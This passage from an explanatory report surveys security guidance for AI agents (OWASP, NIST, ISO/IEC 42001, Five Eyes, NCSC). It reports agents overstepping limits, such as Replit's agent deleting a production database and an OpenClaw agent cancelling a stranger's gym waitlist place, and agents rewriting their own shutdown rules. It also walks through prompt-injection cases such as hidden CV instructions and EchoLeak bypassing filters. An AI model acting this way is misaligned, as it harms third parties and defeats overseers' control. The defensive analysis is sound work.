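- **Cascading failures (ASI08):** one fault spreads through connected agents, as when a false alarm leads several of them to shut down healthy systems.
- **Human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09):** people approve harmful actions because the agent's explanation sounds authoritative.
- **Rogue agents (ASI10):** an agent departs from its intended purpose and does harm, as when Replit's programming agent deleted a production database.

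### Least agency

OWASP's principle of least agency goes beyond least privilege. It also limits how much the agent decides for itself and calls for first considering whether the task needs an agent.

In its separate list for language model applications, OWASP calls the underlying problem excessive agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives its three main causes as too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Least privilege addresses permissions and, to some extent, functions, but an agent with the right permissions can still have too much autonomy.

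Suppose two recruitment agents have the same database account and mailbox. One sends interview invitations as soon as it has ranked the applicants, while the other waits for a recruiter to approve them. The second has the same privileges but less agency. A third design could replace the agent with an ordinary program that fetches each CV and uses a model only to score it, so the model never chooses a tool.

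An employer that reduces an agent's agency loses some of the labour savings it bought the agent for. The principle does not include a way to measure how much autonomy a task needs, so two companies could both claim to follow it while giving their agents very different degrees of freedom.

### How much of the ranking rests on data

OWASP describes the agentic list as data-driven, but the published evidence consists mostly of examples. In their launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an incident for six of the ten categories, but none for identity abuse, inter-agent communication, cascading failures or human trust. They call the ten risks "the lived experience of the first generation of agentic adopters", a stronger claim than their two leading examples support. Researchers found EchoLeak before any known exploitation, and the Amazon Q code failed to run. The Replit deletion did cause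 damage. These cases show that such failures are possible, but they cannot show that goal hijacking should rank first and rogue agents tenth.

The choice and order of the risks therefore depend heavily on expert judgement. Some of the experts are government researchers, but others work for companies that sell security products for agents. Michael Bargury, for instance, sat on the review board and is chief technology officer of Zenity, one such company. These commercial interests are a reason to want independent data on how often the risks occur, though they don't make the risks less real.

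OWASP did use such data when it revised its list for language model applications in August 2026. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automated classifiers found that 6,639 had enough detail to sort. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said it was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the ranking. Cyber Security News reports that the community vote still counted for roughly 75% of the ranking and the incident data for 25%.

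Prompt injection stayed first and sensitive information disclosure second. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use of a model's computing resources) from tenth to sixth, and misinformation from ninth to seventh. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists supply chain risks fourth, data and model poisoning fifth, hidden context exposure eighth, vector and embedding weaknesses ninth, and improper output handling tenth.

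Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop injections, so few clean examples reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if injections seldom caused serious harm, and the incident records alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

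Classification may also affect the count. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, a copy of Microsoft's vulnerability record for EchoLeak, calls it an "Information Disclosure Vulnerability" but lists the underlying weakness as injection. Sorting incidents by effect would put EchoLeak in OWASP's second category, while sorting them by cause would put it in the first.

The evidence for excessive agency is more consistent. In OWASP's September announcement (2026), Bargury says that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. Fidelis Security describes ASI02 (tool misuse) as the agentic version of excessive agency, so the finding gives some indirect support to tool misuse's high place on the agentic list. No comparable count supports the order of the agentic list as a whole.

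### The Agent Control Standard

Developers who have a list of controls must still work out where in the software to enforce them. The Agent Control Standard (ACS), an open-source specification, is meant to give every agent platform the same set of checkpoints. Contributors led by Bargury and his Zenity colleague Rock Lambros launched it in May 2026, and it became part of OWASP's project later that year.

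An agent platform that adopts ACS provides "hooks", points at which other software can inspect what the agent is about to do. A hook fires when the agent receives input, calls a tool, stores a memory, runs code or starts another agent. A policy check then returns a verdict (allow, deny or modify) before the action reaches a live system. For example, an employer could write a rule that denies any email containing more than one applicant's record. The rule would block such an email even if hidden text in a CV had persuaded the agent to send it, provided the check could reliably recognise applicants' records.

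Enforcement is the first of three layers. The second records the agent's actions in a common log format, and the third keeps a current inventory of the agent's components. Pillar Security's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* describes the first release as version 0.1.0 and says companies can adopt the more demanding features separately. The Microsoft Agent Control Specification is a different project with almost the same name and the same initials.

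ACS defines where a rule can run, but the company still has to write a good rule. A hook can check whether a recruitment agent ranked candidates fairly only if someone has first worked out how to test for that. Following the specification also doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, as following a harmonised standard can under EU law.

### How MITRE ATLAS catalogues the same attacks

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as gaining access or getting data out. It also includes case studies that break an attack into steps.

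ATLAS has an entry for prompt injection, with direct and indirect forms, and separate entries for poisoning an agent's context and extracting data through its tools. An analyst could therefore describe EchoLeak as a sequence that begins with an indirect injection and ends with data leaving the company. OWASP uses EchoLeak as an example of one category, ASI01, which is less useful than the sequence to an investigator who needs to know where a defence might have interrupted the attack.

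ATLAS covers only what attackers do, and it does not rank its techniques. ASI02, unlike ATLAS, also covers an agent that deletes valid records because it misread an honest request. A company can use ATLAS and the OWASP agentic list together to plan for both attacks and mistakes. OWASP's 2026 list for language model applications includes references to ATLAS.

### Using the list as an audit checklist

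Because the categories overlap, an auditor who scores them separately can count one problem several times. In LatticeFlow's checks for agents built on Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, the check for whether the platform can validate tool output always fails because the platform does not support that feature. This check appears under four controls in three categories (goal hijack, code execution and memory poisoning), so one missing feature produces four failures. An auditor can also count one safeguard several times, since a single check for human approval counts towards at least five categories.

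Some of the checks are also weaker than the controls they are supposed to test. The control for untrusted input calls for text to pass through safeguards before it can influence the agent. But one of its checks tests only whether the system prompt tells the agent to treat input as untrusted and apply such safeguards, and an attacker may persuade a model to disregard that instruction. The approval check tests whether a person must approve every action that the operator has designated as high-risk. If an employer does not designate outgoing email as high-risk, its recruitment agent could pass the check and still email out the applicant database. Two of the nine controls for ASI01 and ASI02 have no automated check.

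EchoLeak shows that a control can be present and still fail. Before the attack, an auditor could have confirmed that the system had an injection filter, link removal and a list of approved domains. The attack bypassed all three, using one of the approved domains to do so.

Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, a guide from a security vendor, warns that none of OWASP's overlapping lists is a complete security checklist. The agentic list is more useful as a source of attacks to test. For the recruitment agent, an auditor could submit a CV with hidden instructions and trace their effect on the ranking, the database query and the outgoing email. Repeating the test with the injection filter off would show whether the agent's permissions alone can keep the records inside the company.

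## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 applied to agents

OWASP's list gives a company attacks to try on its agent, but someone in the company still has to order the tests, decide what result is good enough and take a tool away if the agent fails. Two general frameworks help to organise that work. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 that December. Both cover any AI system, including agents, but they came out before companies used agents widely. NIST and others have since begun adding material about agents, though much of NIST's was still unfinished in December 2026.

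### The four functions of the NIST framework

The NIST framework is voluntary, and organisations cannot be certified against it. It divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each consists of outcomes that an organisation should reach, such as keeping an inventory of its AI systems. The 2023 text does not mention prompt injection. The 2024 companion profile for generative AI does, but a company still has to work out what the functions require for an agent with tools. The table shows what the employer with the recruitment agent might do.

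| Function | Tool access | Hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Decide who may give the agent a new tool and who may withdraw one | Set the acceptable risk before anyone sees the test results |
| Map | List the agent's tools and accounts, and what they could do in combination | List every source of text that outsiders can write, such as CVs and email replies |
| Measure | Log in with the agent's account and try actions that should fail | Attack the agent repeatedly, changing the attack after each failure |
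| Manage | Remove excess permissions and require approval for risky actions that remain | Stop a hijacked agent, cancel its credentials and retest it before restarting |

The Govern function covers policies, roles and accountability. If nobody controls which tools the agent gets, a recruiter might connect it to the payroll system to save time, and no one would review the change. Setting the acceptable risk early matters because a team that has already promised a launch date will be tempted to accept whatever attack success rate the tests measure.

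Speeki's vendor guide, *Mapping your AI risk landscape*, explains that mapping means understanding a system's context, risks and possible effects on people before deployment. For an agent, the most useful result is a set of routes by which text written by a stranger could reach tools that can do harm. In the recruitment example, a plain list of tools would not reveal the route from a CV through the database to the mail system.

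The measure function includes outcomes for security assessment, but the framework does not prescribe an attack, a number of attempts or a pass mark. An employer could meet its wording by testing only a fixed attack that the model already resists. According to Speeki's *Measuring agentic AI risk*, the function also requires organisations to document risks they cannot measure. The recruitment agent probably carries such a risk, since hidden keywords can distort a ranking without leaving an obvious sign of an attack.

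Under the Manage function, the company acts on what it has found. It can restrict the agent, accept the remaining risk or decide not to deploy. The framework also calls for a way to switch off a system that departs from its intended use. Stopping an agent's model may not be enough, because any tasks a hijacked agent has scheduled or logins it has created will keep working until someone removes them.

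NIST lets each organisation set its own acceptable level of risk, so two organisations could carry out all four of the framework's functions and reach opposite decisions about the same agent. The framework remains current, and NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated on 30 September 2026, lists it along with a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks

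ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. It has the same basic structure as ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security. The organisation must assess its AI risks, decide how to treat them, consider the effects on people and society, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data, suppliers and the use of AI systems. The organisation declares which controls it applies and justifies any it leaves out.

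Unlike the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 allows an independent body to certify a company. Auditors usually review the company's documents first and then check whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks.

At the employer, an auditor might find that the risk assessment covers prompt injection, that a named engineer is responsible for it, and that the engineer restricted the agent's database permissions after a test went badly. These records would be good evidence of a working process, but the auditor would not normally test the agent by submitting a CV with hidden instructions. If the engineer's test used an old attack, the records could be in order while the agent was still easy to hijack.

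The certificate also has a defined scope. If the firm that sells the agent is certified for its development work, the certificate does not cover the mailbox and database account that the employer connects to the agent.

Certification is still useful because the results of a single attack test go out of date, while a management system should require the company to test again and make someone responsible for acting on the results. A customer choosing between two agents would have reason to ask for both the certificate and recent attack results.

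### Berkeley's profile for agents

A profile adapts the NIST framework to a particular technology or sector. Researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity wrote one for general-purpose models, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025). In February 2026 the centre published its *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, by Nada Madkour and five co-authors.

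PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports the argument that risk management centred on the model cannot deal adequately with systems that make their own decisions and pursue sub-goals. Testing only the model would miss the risks from the recruitment agent's database account and mailbox.

The profile treats autonomy as a matter of degree and adds governance controls for more autonomous agents. An employer following this approach would want stronger evidence before letting the recruitment agent send invitations unreviewed than before letting it draft them. The profile also supplements the measure function. According to Speeki's guide to measurement, companies' usual evaluations do not reliably capture risks such as collusion between agents, deceptive alignment (where a model only appears to share its developer's aims) and the pursuit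 of goals over long periods.

The profile covers agents that undermine human oversight, as well as whether a person can stop an agent. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) accepts that agents undermining oversight, self-replication, and misinformation that spreads between agents are real risks. It objects that the proposed controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address", because they still rely on an architecture designed for single models.

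The title of the Stanford article describes the simplest case, in which an agent's permissions and shutdown rules sit in a file that the agent can edit. An attacker who hijacks the agent could have it rewrite the rules, and an agent blocked by a rule might do the same without an attacker. The shutdown control would then fail when somebody needed it. The objection is strongest for coding agents, which often have broad access to files and can run commands. It is weaker for a recruitment agent whose three tools cannot reach its own settings. In both cases, the practical answer is to store the rules where the agent's account cannot change them and to test that restriction.

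The Berkeley profile is complete, and any company can use it now. But it is an academic publication rather than official NIST guidance, and it has no legal force.

### NIST's control overlays and cybersecurity profile

NIST's work on agents starts from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls. US federal agencies have to select controls from it, and many companies choose to. Because the catalogue covers information systems in general, its least-privilege control applies to an AI agent's account as well as a payroll clerk's.

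An overlay is a set of controls selected and adapted for one kind of use. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as "fully-specified", with added guidance on how to apply the controls. An overlay for agents could specify, for example, whether an agent that starts a second agent may pass on all its permissions. The August 2025 concept paper proposed separate use cases for single agents and for multiple agents, which NIST describes as working together towards complex goals with limited human supervision.

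The agent overlays are the last in the queue. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an outline from January, sets out five volumes:

1. an overview of the method
2. predictive AI, such as a model that scores loan applications
3. generative AI
4. controls for AI developers
5. single-agent and multi-agent systems, now combined in one volume

NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two by the end of June 2026 and to finalise the whole series in 2027. In early December 2026, however, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only the January outline for predictive AI and listed no draft for agents, so the schedule appears to have slipped. Predictive models seldom call tools, so the outline will be of limited help to someone deciding what a recruitment agent should be allowed to do with its mailbox.

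NIST's separate cybersecurity profile for AI, the Cyber AI Profile, applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and withstanding attacks that use AI. Only the first of these directly concerns the hijacking of a company's own agent. The Cybersecurity Framework has functions for detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering, so it covers a successful hijack in more detail than the AI Risk Management Framework does, but it offers less on an unfair ranking. NIST released the profile as a preliminary draft in December 2025 and held a workshop on it in January 2026. A company can take ideas from the draft, but its wording is likely to change.

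### The January 2026 request for information

On 8 January 2026 CAISI, the NIST centre that had run the hijacking tests, asked the public how to secure AI agents. It limited the request to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, which excluded ordinary chatbots. It also excluded the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. NIST named three sources of risk that come from having a machine learning model inside the system:

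- **Adversarial attacks:** an attacker influences the model through the data it learns from or the data it reads in use. Indirect prompt injection is the main example.
- **Backdoors:** someone has deliberately built hidden behaviour into the model.
- **Uncompromised models:** the model does harm although nobody has tampered with it, for instance through specification gaming.

The request's categories are not sharply separated. It lists data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data, under adversarial attacks, whereas NIST's plain-language announcement uses it as an example of an insecure model. More importantly, the request also covers uncompromised models, which makes an agent's own mistakes a security problem whenever they threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data. This includes an agent that deletes valid records after misreading an instruction, so a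 company that described only its injection filter would not fully answer the request.

The five groups of questions covered threats, security practices, assessment methods, limits on the agent's environment, and wider matters such as research priorities and other countries' approaches. On security practices, CAISI asked separately about controls in the model, controls in the surrounding system, and human oversight, and asked how mature each was. It also asked where existing cybersecurity practices might not suit agents.

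Some of CAISI's questions addressed gaps that the recruitment case exposes. CAISI asked what information model developers should give to companies that build agents on their models, and whether publishing it could create new weaknesses. An employer needs to know which attacks have worked on the underlying model, but a detailed list would also help attackers. CAISI also asked how far companies can undo an agent's unwanted actions. The employer could restore a deleted record from a backup, but it could not recall a database that the agent had already emailed to a stranger.

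Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, counted more than 80 substantive comments. In May, NIST published its own analysis, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new threats, that security worries are holding back adoption, and that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted government to provide implementation guidance, help companies share information and promote standards. The commenters chose to respond, and some presumably sell agents or security products, so their views are better evidence of what the industry wants than of how often agents fail.

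### The AI Agent Standards Initiative and its results

CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, while the request was still open. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out three lines of work: helping industry develop standards, supporting open-source protocols that agents use to communicate, and researching agent security and identity. NIST promised guidelines and other deliverables "in the months ahead". NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) adds that the agency will look for gaps in existing standards and develop security evaluations that consumers can use to compare agents.

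The most visible progress since then has been on identity, meaning how a computer system identifies which agent is making a request and on whose behalf. Shortly before the launch, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to show how to apply existing identity standards to agents. The project does not aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources, although later versions may, as Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* points out. It would therefore help the employer manage its own recruitment agent, but not the agents that applicants might use to contact it.

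NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August post based partly on comments on that proposal, describes mistakes companies make with agent identity. Some people give an agent their own password. If a recruiter does this and the agent then emails out the applicant database, the log will show that the recruiter sent it. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to the person or system operating it.

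Other companies give agents long-lived access tokens, digital passes that a program presents to a service. An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it, and people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST recommends tokens that expire quickly and cover only a narrow task. A technique called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession also ties a token to a cryptographic key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

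These measures would limit what a hijacked agent can reach but, as a reader commented under the post, would not control how it uses the access it legitimately has. NIST does not present human approval as an easy remedy, because people who receive too many requests start to approve them without thinking.

In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. These apply to tokens in general, and NIST began work on them before the Initiative. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a second post on agent identity, followed on 27 October. NIST also plans a resource hub and further publications.

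The centre behind the Initiative has changed its name twice. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*, and became CAISI when the Trump administration overhauled it in 2025, according to CIO Dive. An executive order of 29 September 2026 then required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it used that name when it co-wrote NIST, NSA and CISA's incident practices. NIST renamed the overlay project on 20 October but left older documents unchanged, so finding its guidance on agents requires searching under both terms.

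### Voluntary guidance and the pace of deployment

This programme is open to criticism because NIST has spent much of 2026 consulting while companies put agents to work. Its output specific to agents is largely a request for comments, a summary of the answers, a concept paper and blog posts. In the August post, NIST concedes that early deployments are "prioritizing feature development and immediate value over security". An employer that connected an agent to its applicant database in January would still have had no NIST overlay to follow in December. Because the guidance is voluntary, the companies that take the most risks will be free to ignore it when it arrives.

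There is a reasonable case for this approach. Knowledge about attacks and defences changes quickly, so a legal rule that named a particular filter or test in early 2025 might have required something obsolete a year later. In the October incident practices, the agencies say they expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details. Consultation also lets NIST learn from companies' experience of running agents, much of which they do not publish.

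Voluntary guidance can become a requirement in practice in other ways. Pillsbury, a law firm, expects that the Initiative may lead to guidance that shapes procurement requirements, supplier checks and possibly regulators' expectations of the companies they supervise. It notes that many organisations already base their AI governance on the NIST framework. However, pressure from customers does little for job applicants when the employer is small and doesn't question its suppliers.

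The flexibility argument also depends on NIST revising and publishing quickly. Guidance that doesn't appear until 2027 loses much of its advantage over legislation. The delay is less of an excuse for companies, because the most useful measures against a database leak don't depend on new agent standards. According to the August post, the means to issue short-lived, narrowly limited credentials already exist, and the employer could use them to restrict its recruitment agent without waiting for the overlay.

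## The Five Eyes guidance on adopting agentic AI

On 1 May 2026, while NIST was still preparing its overlay for agents, six cyber security agencies from the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published advice that companies could use immediately. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with two US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), and with the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the 30-page document the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agentic AI and counts more than 100 recommendations in it.

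The agencies wrote for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure. They group the recommendations by stage (design, development, deployment and operation) and say whether each stage mainly concerns developers, vendors or operators. An employer that buys an AI recruitment agent is an operator, but the agencies suggest that operators also consult the design recommendations when choosing a product. The guidance has no legal force, although Mayer Brown thinks it may influence what regulators expect.

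### Five categories of risk

| Category | What goes wrong | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker takes over its identity | An attacker uses a procurement agent's rights to alter contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the system up badly, for example by checking permissions only at start-up | An attacker moves from a customer support agent to the agents that handle billing and refunds |
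| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, deceives people or obeys an attacker | A patching agent deletes firewall logs |
| Structure | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Agents pass unclear subtasks back and forth, then accept each other's invented results as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and the logs do not show where the error began |

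Unlike OWASP's list, the guidance has no separate category for goal hijacking. The agencies discuss prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from language models, as a consequence of connecting agents to outside data, and as a behaviour risk. The boundaries between the categories are also loose. For example, the patching scenario appears under behaviour, even though the agent did what the user asked and the main fault was in its permissions.

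### The procurement agent

The procurement agent described earlier becomes a confused deputy when an attacker compromises a low-risk tool and uses the agent's rights to alter contracts and approve payments. The organisation gave the agent broad access to avoid delays and reviewed its permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents have also come to rely on the procurement agent's output.

Of the recommended controls, a central policy service that checks permissions at every request best addresses the contract changes. When the agent asks to change a contract, the service can check whether the agent's current task calls for that change. This works only if the organisation has also narrowed the agent's rights. If the rules let the agent edit any contract at any time, the service will approve the attacker's request just as it would a genuine one.

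Payments are harder because approving them is part of the agent's job. The agencies recommend that a person approve every high-impact action before it runs, which would stop the attacker if the approver noticed that something was wrong with the payment.

### The patching agent

In the patching scenario, an insider asks the agent to clean up the firewall logs, which the agent already has permission to delete, so the attack doesn't require a compromised tool. A filter that looks for hidden instructions in documents would not catch this request, because the insider typed it openly.

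Two of the agencies' recommendations address this directly. The stronger one is to run agents in isolated environments with no write access to logs. A patching agent doesn't need to change firewall logs, so the organisation loses nothing by removing that access, and the deletion then fails however the insider words the request. The other is to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. That would have stopped the insider only if the reviewer had refused a request that sounded like routine tidying.

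The agencies also recommend checking each requester against a list of authorised groups. The insider did not belong to the IT group with authority over the logs, so this check could have blocked the request too. It would not stop a malicious member of that group, but removing write access would.

### Identity and permission checks

The agencies want each agent to have a separate cryptographic identity. The agent signs its requests with a secret key, and the receiving service can verify the signature without knowing the key. A registry lists the approved agents and their roles, and services refuse any agent or key that is not on it. Operators should periodically compare the registry with the agents that are running, which would also help them find agents that someone forgot to switch off.

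The agent should supply a new cryptographic proof before each privileged call, so that a thief cannot reuse an old one. It should also prove that it is running the expected, unmodified code. A hijacked agent could still pass both checks, because the attacker has altered only the text that the model reads and left the agent's key and code intact. Identity controls are therefore most useful for stopping impostors and for establishing afterwards which agent acted.

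The customer support scenario shows why permission checks at start-up are not enough. An organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges. When an attacker compromises that component, the agent keeps using stored permission decisions, even for sensitive account functions that should require a new check each time. Checking at each call also lets an operator revoke a permission while the agent is running.

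### Choosing tools

A model chooses between tools partly by reading their descriptions, and the agencies warn that it will choose a tool more often if the description is persuasive. A supplier could attract more calls by describing its search tool as the most accurate and trusted available, and an attacker could do the same for a malicious tool. The agencies therefore recommend writing descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language. "Searches the applicant database by surname" would be a suitable description for one of the recruitment agent's tools.

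A neutral description can still be false, so the agencies also recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and regularly checking that these are secure. This guards against attackers who publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a real one. Listing versions matters because an update can make a safe tool dangerous, as the planted code in Amazon Q could have done. Someone has to maintain the list, since an outdated one may leave an agent with access it should no longer have.

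### Approval, reversal and staged autonomy

The agencies recommend stricter approval for actions with higher stakes. Several agents should have to agree on an action with moderate stakes, and a person should also have to approve one with high stakes. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval, because an agent that made this decision could exempt itself. The agencies' examples of such actions include resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records.

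Agreement between agents may add less protection than it seems to. Attacks in the Gray Swan competition often transferred between models, so text that fools one agent could also fool the agents checking it. Adding a human reviewer avoids that weakness, though people can approve requests without reading them properly.

Reversibility affects how much approval an action needs. The agencies advise operators to classify actions by their likelihood, potential impact and reversibility, and to prioritize reversibility over efficiency until security practices and standards mature. They also recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that operators can restore one that behaved well, but this does not undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending rejections to job applicants.

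Operators should grant autonomy in stages, starting with limited access and close supervision. The recruitment agent might at first only rank applicants, and later draft invitations. It would send them itself only after a long period without serious errors. The agencies say that continuous evaluation should determine when an agent gains or loses autonomy. They do not set a pass mark, so each operator has to choose its own, preferably before seeing the results.

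### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies' most restrictive advice is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would rule out the recruitment agent, which handles personal data and affects people's chances of a job, although EU law permits such uses under strict conditions. The agencies also suggest considering alternatives to an agent, including dropping a repetitive process that has little value.

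The advice does not match how organisations already use agents. The guidance opens by observing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". In its release, the NSA encourages organisations that use agents, including those in the defence sector, to adopt the recommended safeguards. Cybersecurity Dive contrasted the advice with businesses' rush to integrate AI tools into their work.

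Other parts of the guidance also assume riskier uses. Rules for approving high-stakes actions would have little purpose if agents never took any, and the scenarios involve payments, contracts and customer accounts. The conclusion tells organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, which implies that they may later move to riskier ones. This looser reading fits the document as a whole better, but the agencies have not withdrawn the stricter sentence. It still appears in the Canadian edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security last modified on 10 September.

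The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) moved towards the looser reading in a notice issued on 24 July, after OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during a test. It advised starting with "lower-risk use cases" before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges. It also called agents a potential "force multiplier" for cyber defenders, although an agent defending a network would normally need access to sensitive systems.

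A strict limit to low-risk tasks would be simple to follow if organisations could agree on which tasks qualify, but the guidance does not define "low-risk". Operators can start with its three criteria for classifying actions (impact, likelihood and reversibility). However, when they assign a task, they may not foresee which actions the agent will take.

### The gym waiting list

On 10 August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man named Andrew had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent program he ran on Anthropic's Claude, to book a gym class. The agent found that it could book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. It also cancelled the place of the person at the top of a waiting list, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. Most people would consider booking a gym class low-risk, and Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) points out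 that marketing for agents nearly always uses booking as an example.

Andrew told the agent to reverse the cancellation, but it could not. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the booking system checked whether a user had the right to make a reservation or join a waiting list on someone's behalf, but made no such check for cancellations. The agent could therefore remove a stranger but not add them back.

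Accounts differ on the order of events. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account in which Andrew first asked whether the agent could move him to the top of the list. *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (Axios, 2026) gives the same order, but The Next Web reports that the agent had cancelled the place before he asked. If Andrew asked first, the agent fulfilled a loosely worded request in a harmful way. Otherwise, the cancellation would be closer to what US agencies later called a control incident.

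The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the case on 11 August. The agency treated the cancellation as a method the user had not explicitly approved for achieving his request, and linked it to specification gaming. It told individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to review the agents' actions, particularly those that might involve other people or outside services.

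A rule requiring approval before any cancellation could have prevented the harm if software outside the model had enforced it. But the decision would have been Andrew's, who stood to gain from the cancellation, and the person on the list would have had no say. A permission check in the booking system was the more dependable safeguard, which would have protected customers from any agent and any dishonest user.

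The notice also warned online services that agents might find and exploit vulnerabilities "at speed and scale". It recommended scanning software for flaws and using appropriate authentication, which establishes who a user is. Better authentication alone would not have helped in this case, because the missing check was authorisation, which establishes what a user may do.

Responsibility for the harm is also unclear. The Next Web cites Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, who said liability under Australian law might fall on the user, the designer of the agent software, the model's developer or the operator of the vulnerable system. The May guidance tells organisations to settle legal accountability in their policies, but such a policy would not bind a gym or its customers.

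### Agent security as ordinary cybersecurity

The missing check in the booking system was a conventional software flaw, which supports one of the guidance's main arguments, that organisations should manage agents within their existing cybersecurity programmes instead of building a separate discipline. Agents run on ordinary hardware, software and networks, and face many of the same threats as other IT systems. An appendix lists measures that organisations should have in place before introducing any agent, including strong authentication, encryption and tested incident response plans.

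The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) repeated this advice in a blog post that New Business republished, telling organisations to apply established security controls from the outset. This is practical for a small employer because the people who already manage staff accounts can also restrict the agent's account. Familiar controls that apply to human users would have protected the contracts and the firewall logs.

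The agencies acknowledge that existing practice does not cover everything and that governance designed for people does not always work for agents. An agent may respond differently to identical prompts, so an investigator may be unable to reproduce a failure. Tests of agent security can also give different results after small changes in wording, and they only partly reflect real conditions. The agencies conclude that these limits make reliable validation nearly impossible.

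The guidance recommends System Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines how the parts of a system, including the people, interact, to find failures that component tests miss. In the earlier example of the agent that disabled security updates to maximise uptime, each component could pass its own test. The danger came from combining an uptime target with permission to turn off updates, which an analysis of the whole system could identify before deployment.

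An ordinary security programme may also miss harms that do not look like a breach, such as an unfair ranking of applicants. Managing agents within cybersecurity makes sense for access and monitoring, but it is not enough to ensure that their results are sound.

### The UK's interim advice of August 2026

The NCSC published further advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice. The advice is mainly for organisations that build environments for agents with significant autonomy, so it directly addresses uses that the strict reading of the May guidance would exclude.

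According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, organisations should first decide how much autonomy the agent needs and how much risk they will accept. They should then write down what the agent may do and any "red lines" it must not cross. The NCSC warns against relying on the safeguards built into a model, or on prompts alone. It also warns that during long tasks, agent software may compress earlier text to fit the model's limits. An important instruction could be lost, so operators may need to repeat critical ones.

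The advice distinguishes three levels of human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves actions beforehand, a person "on the loop" watches and can intervene, and when people are "out of the loop" the agent runs without human review. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight together with software-enforced controls, and wants named people or groups to be responsible for the agent. It also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more staff are available to supervise.

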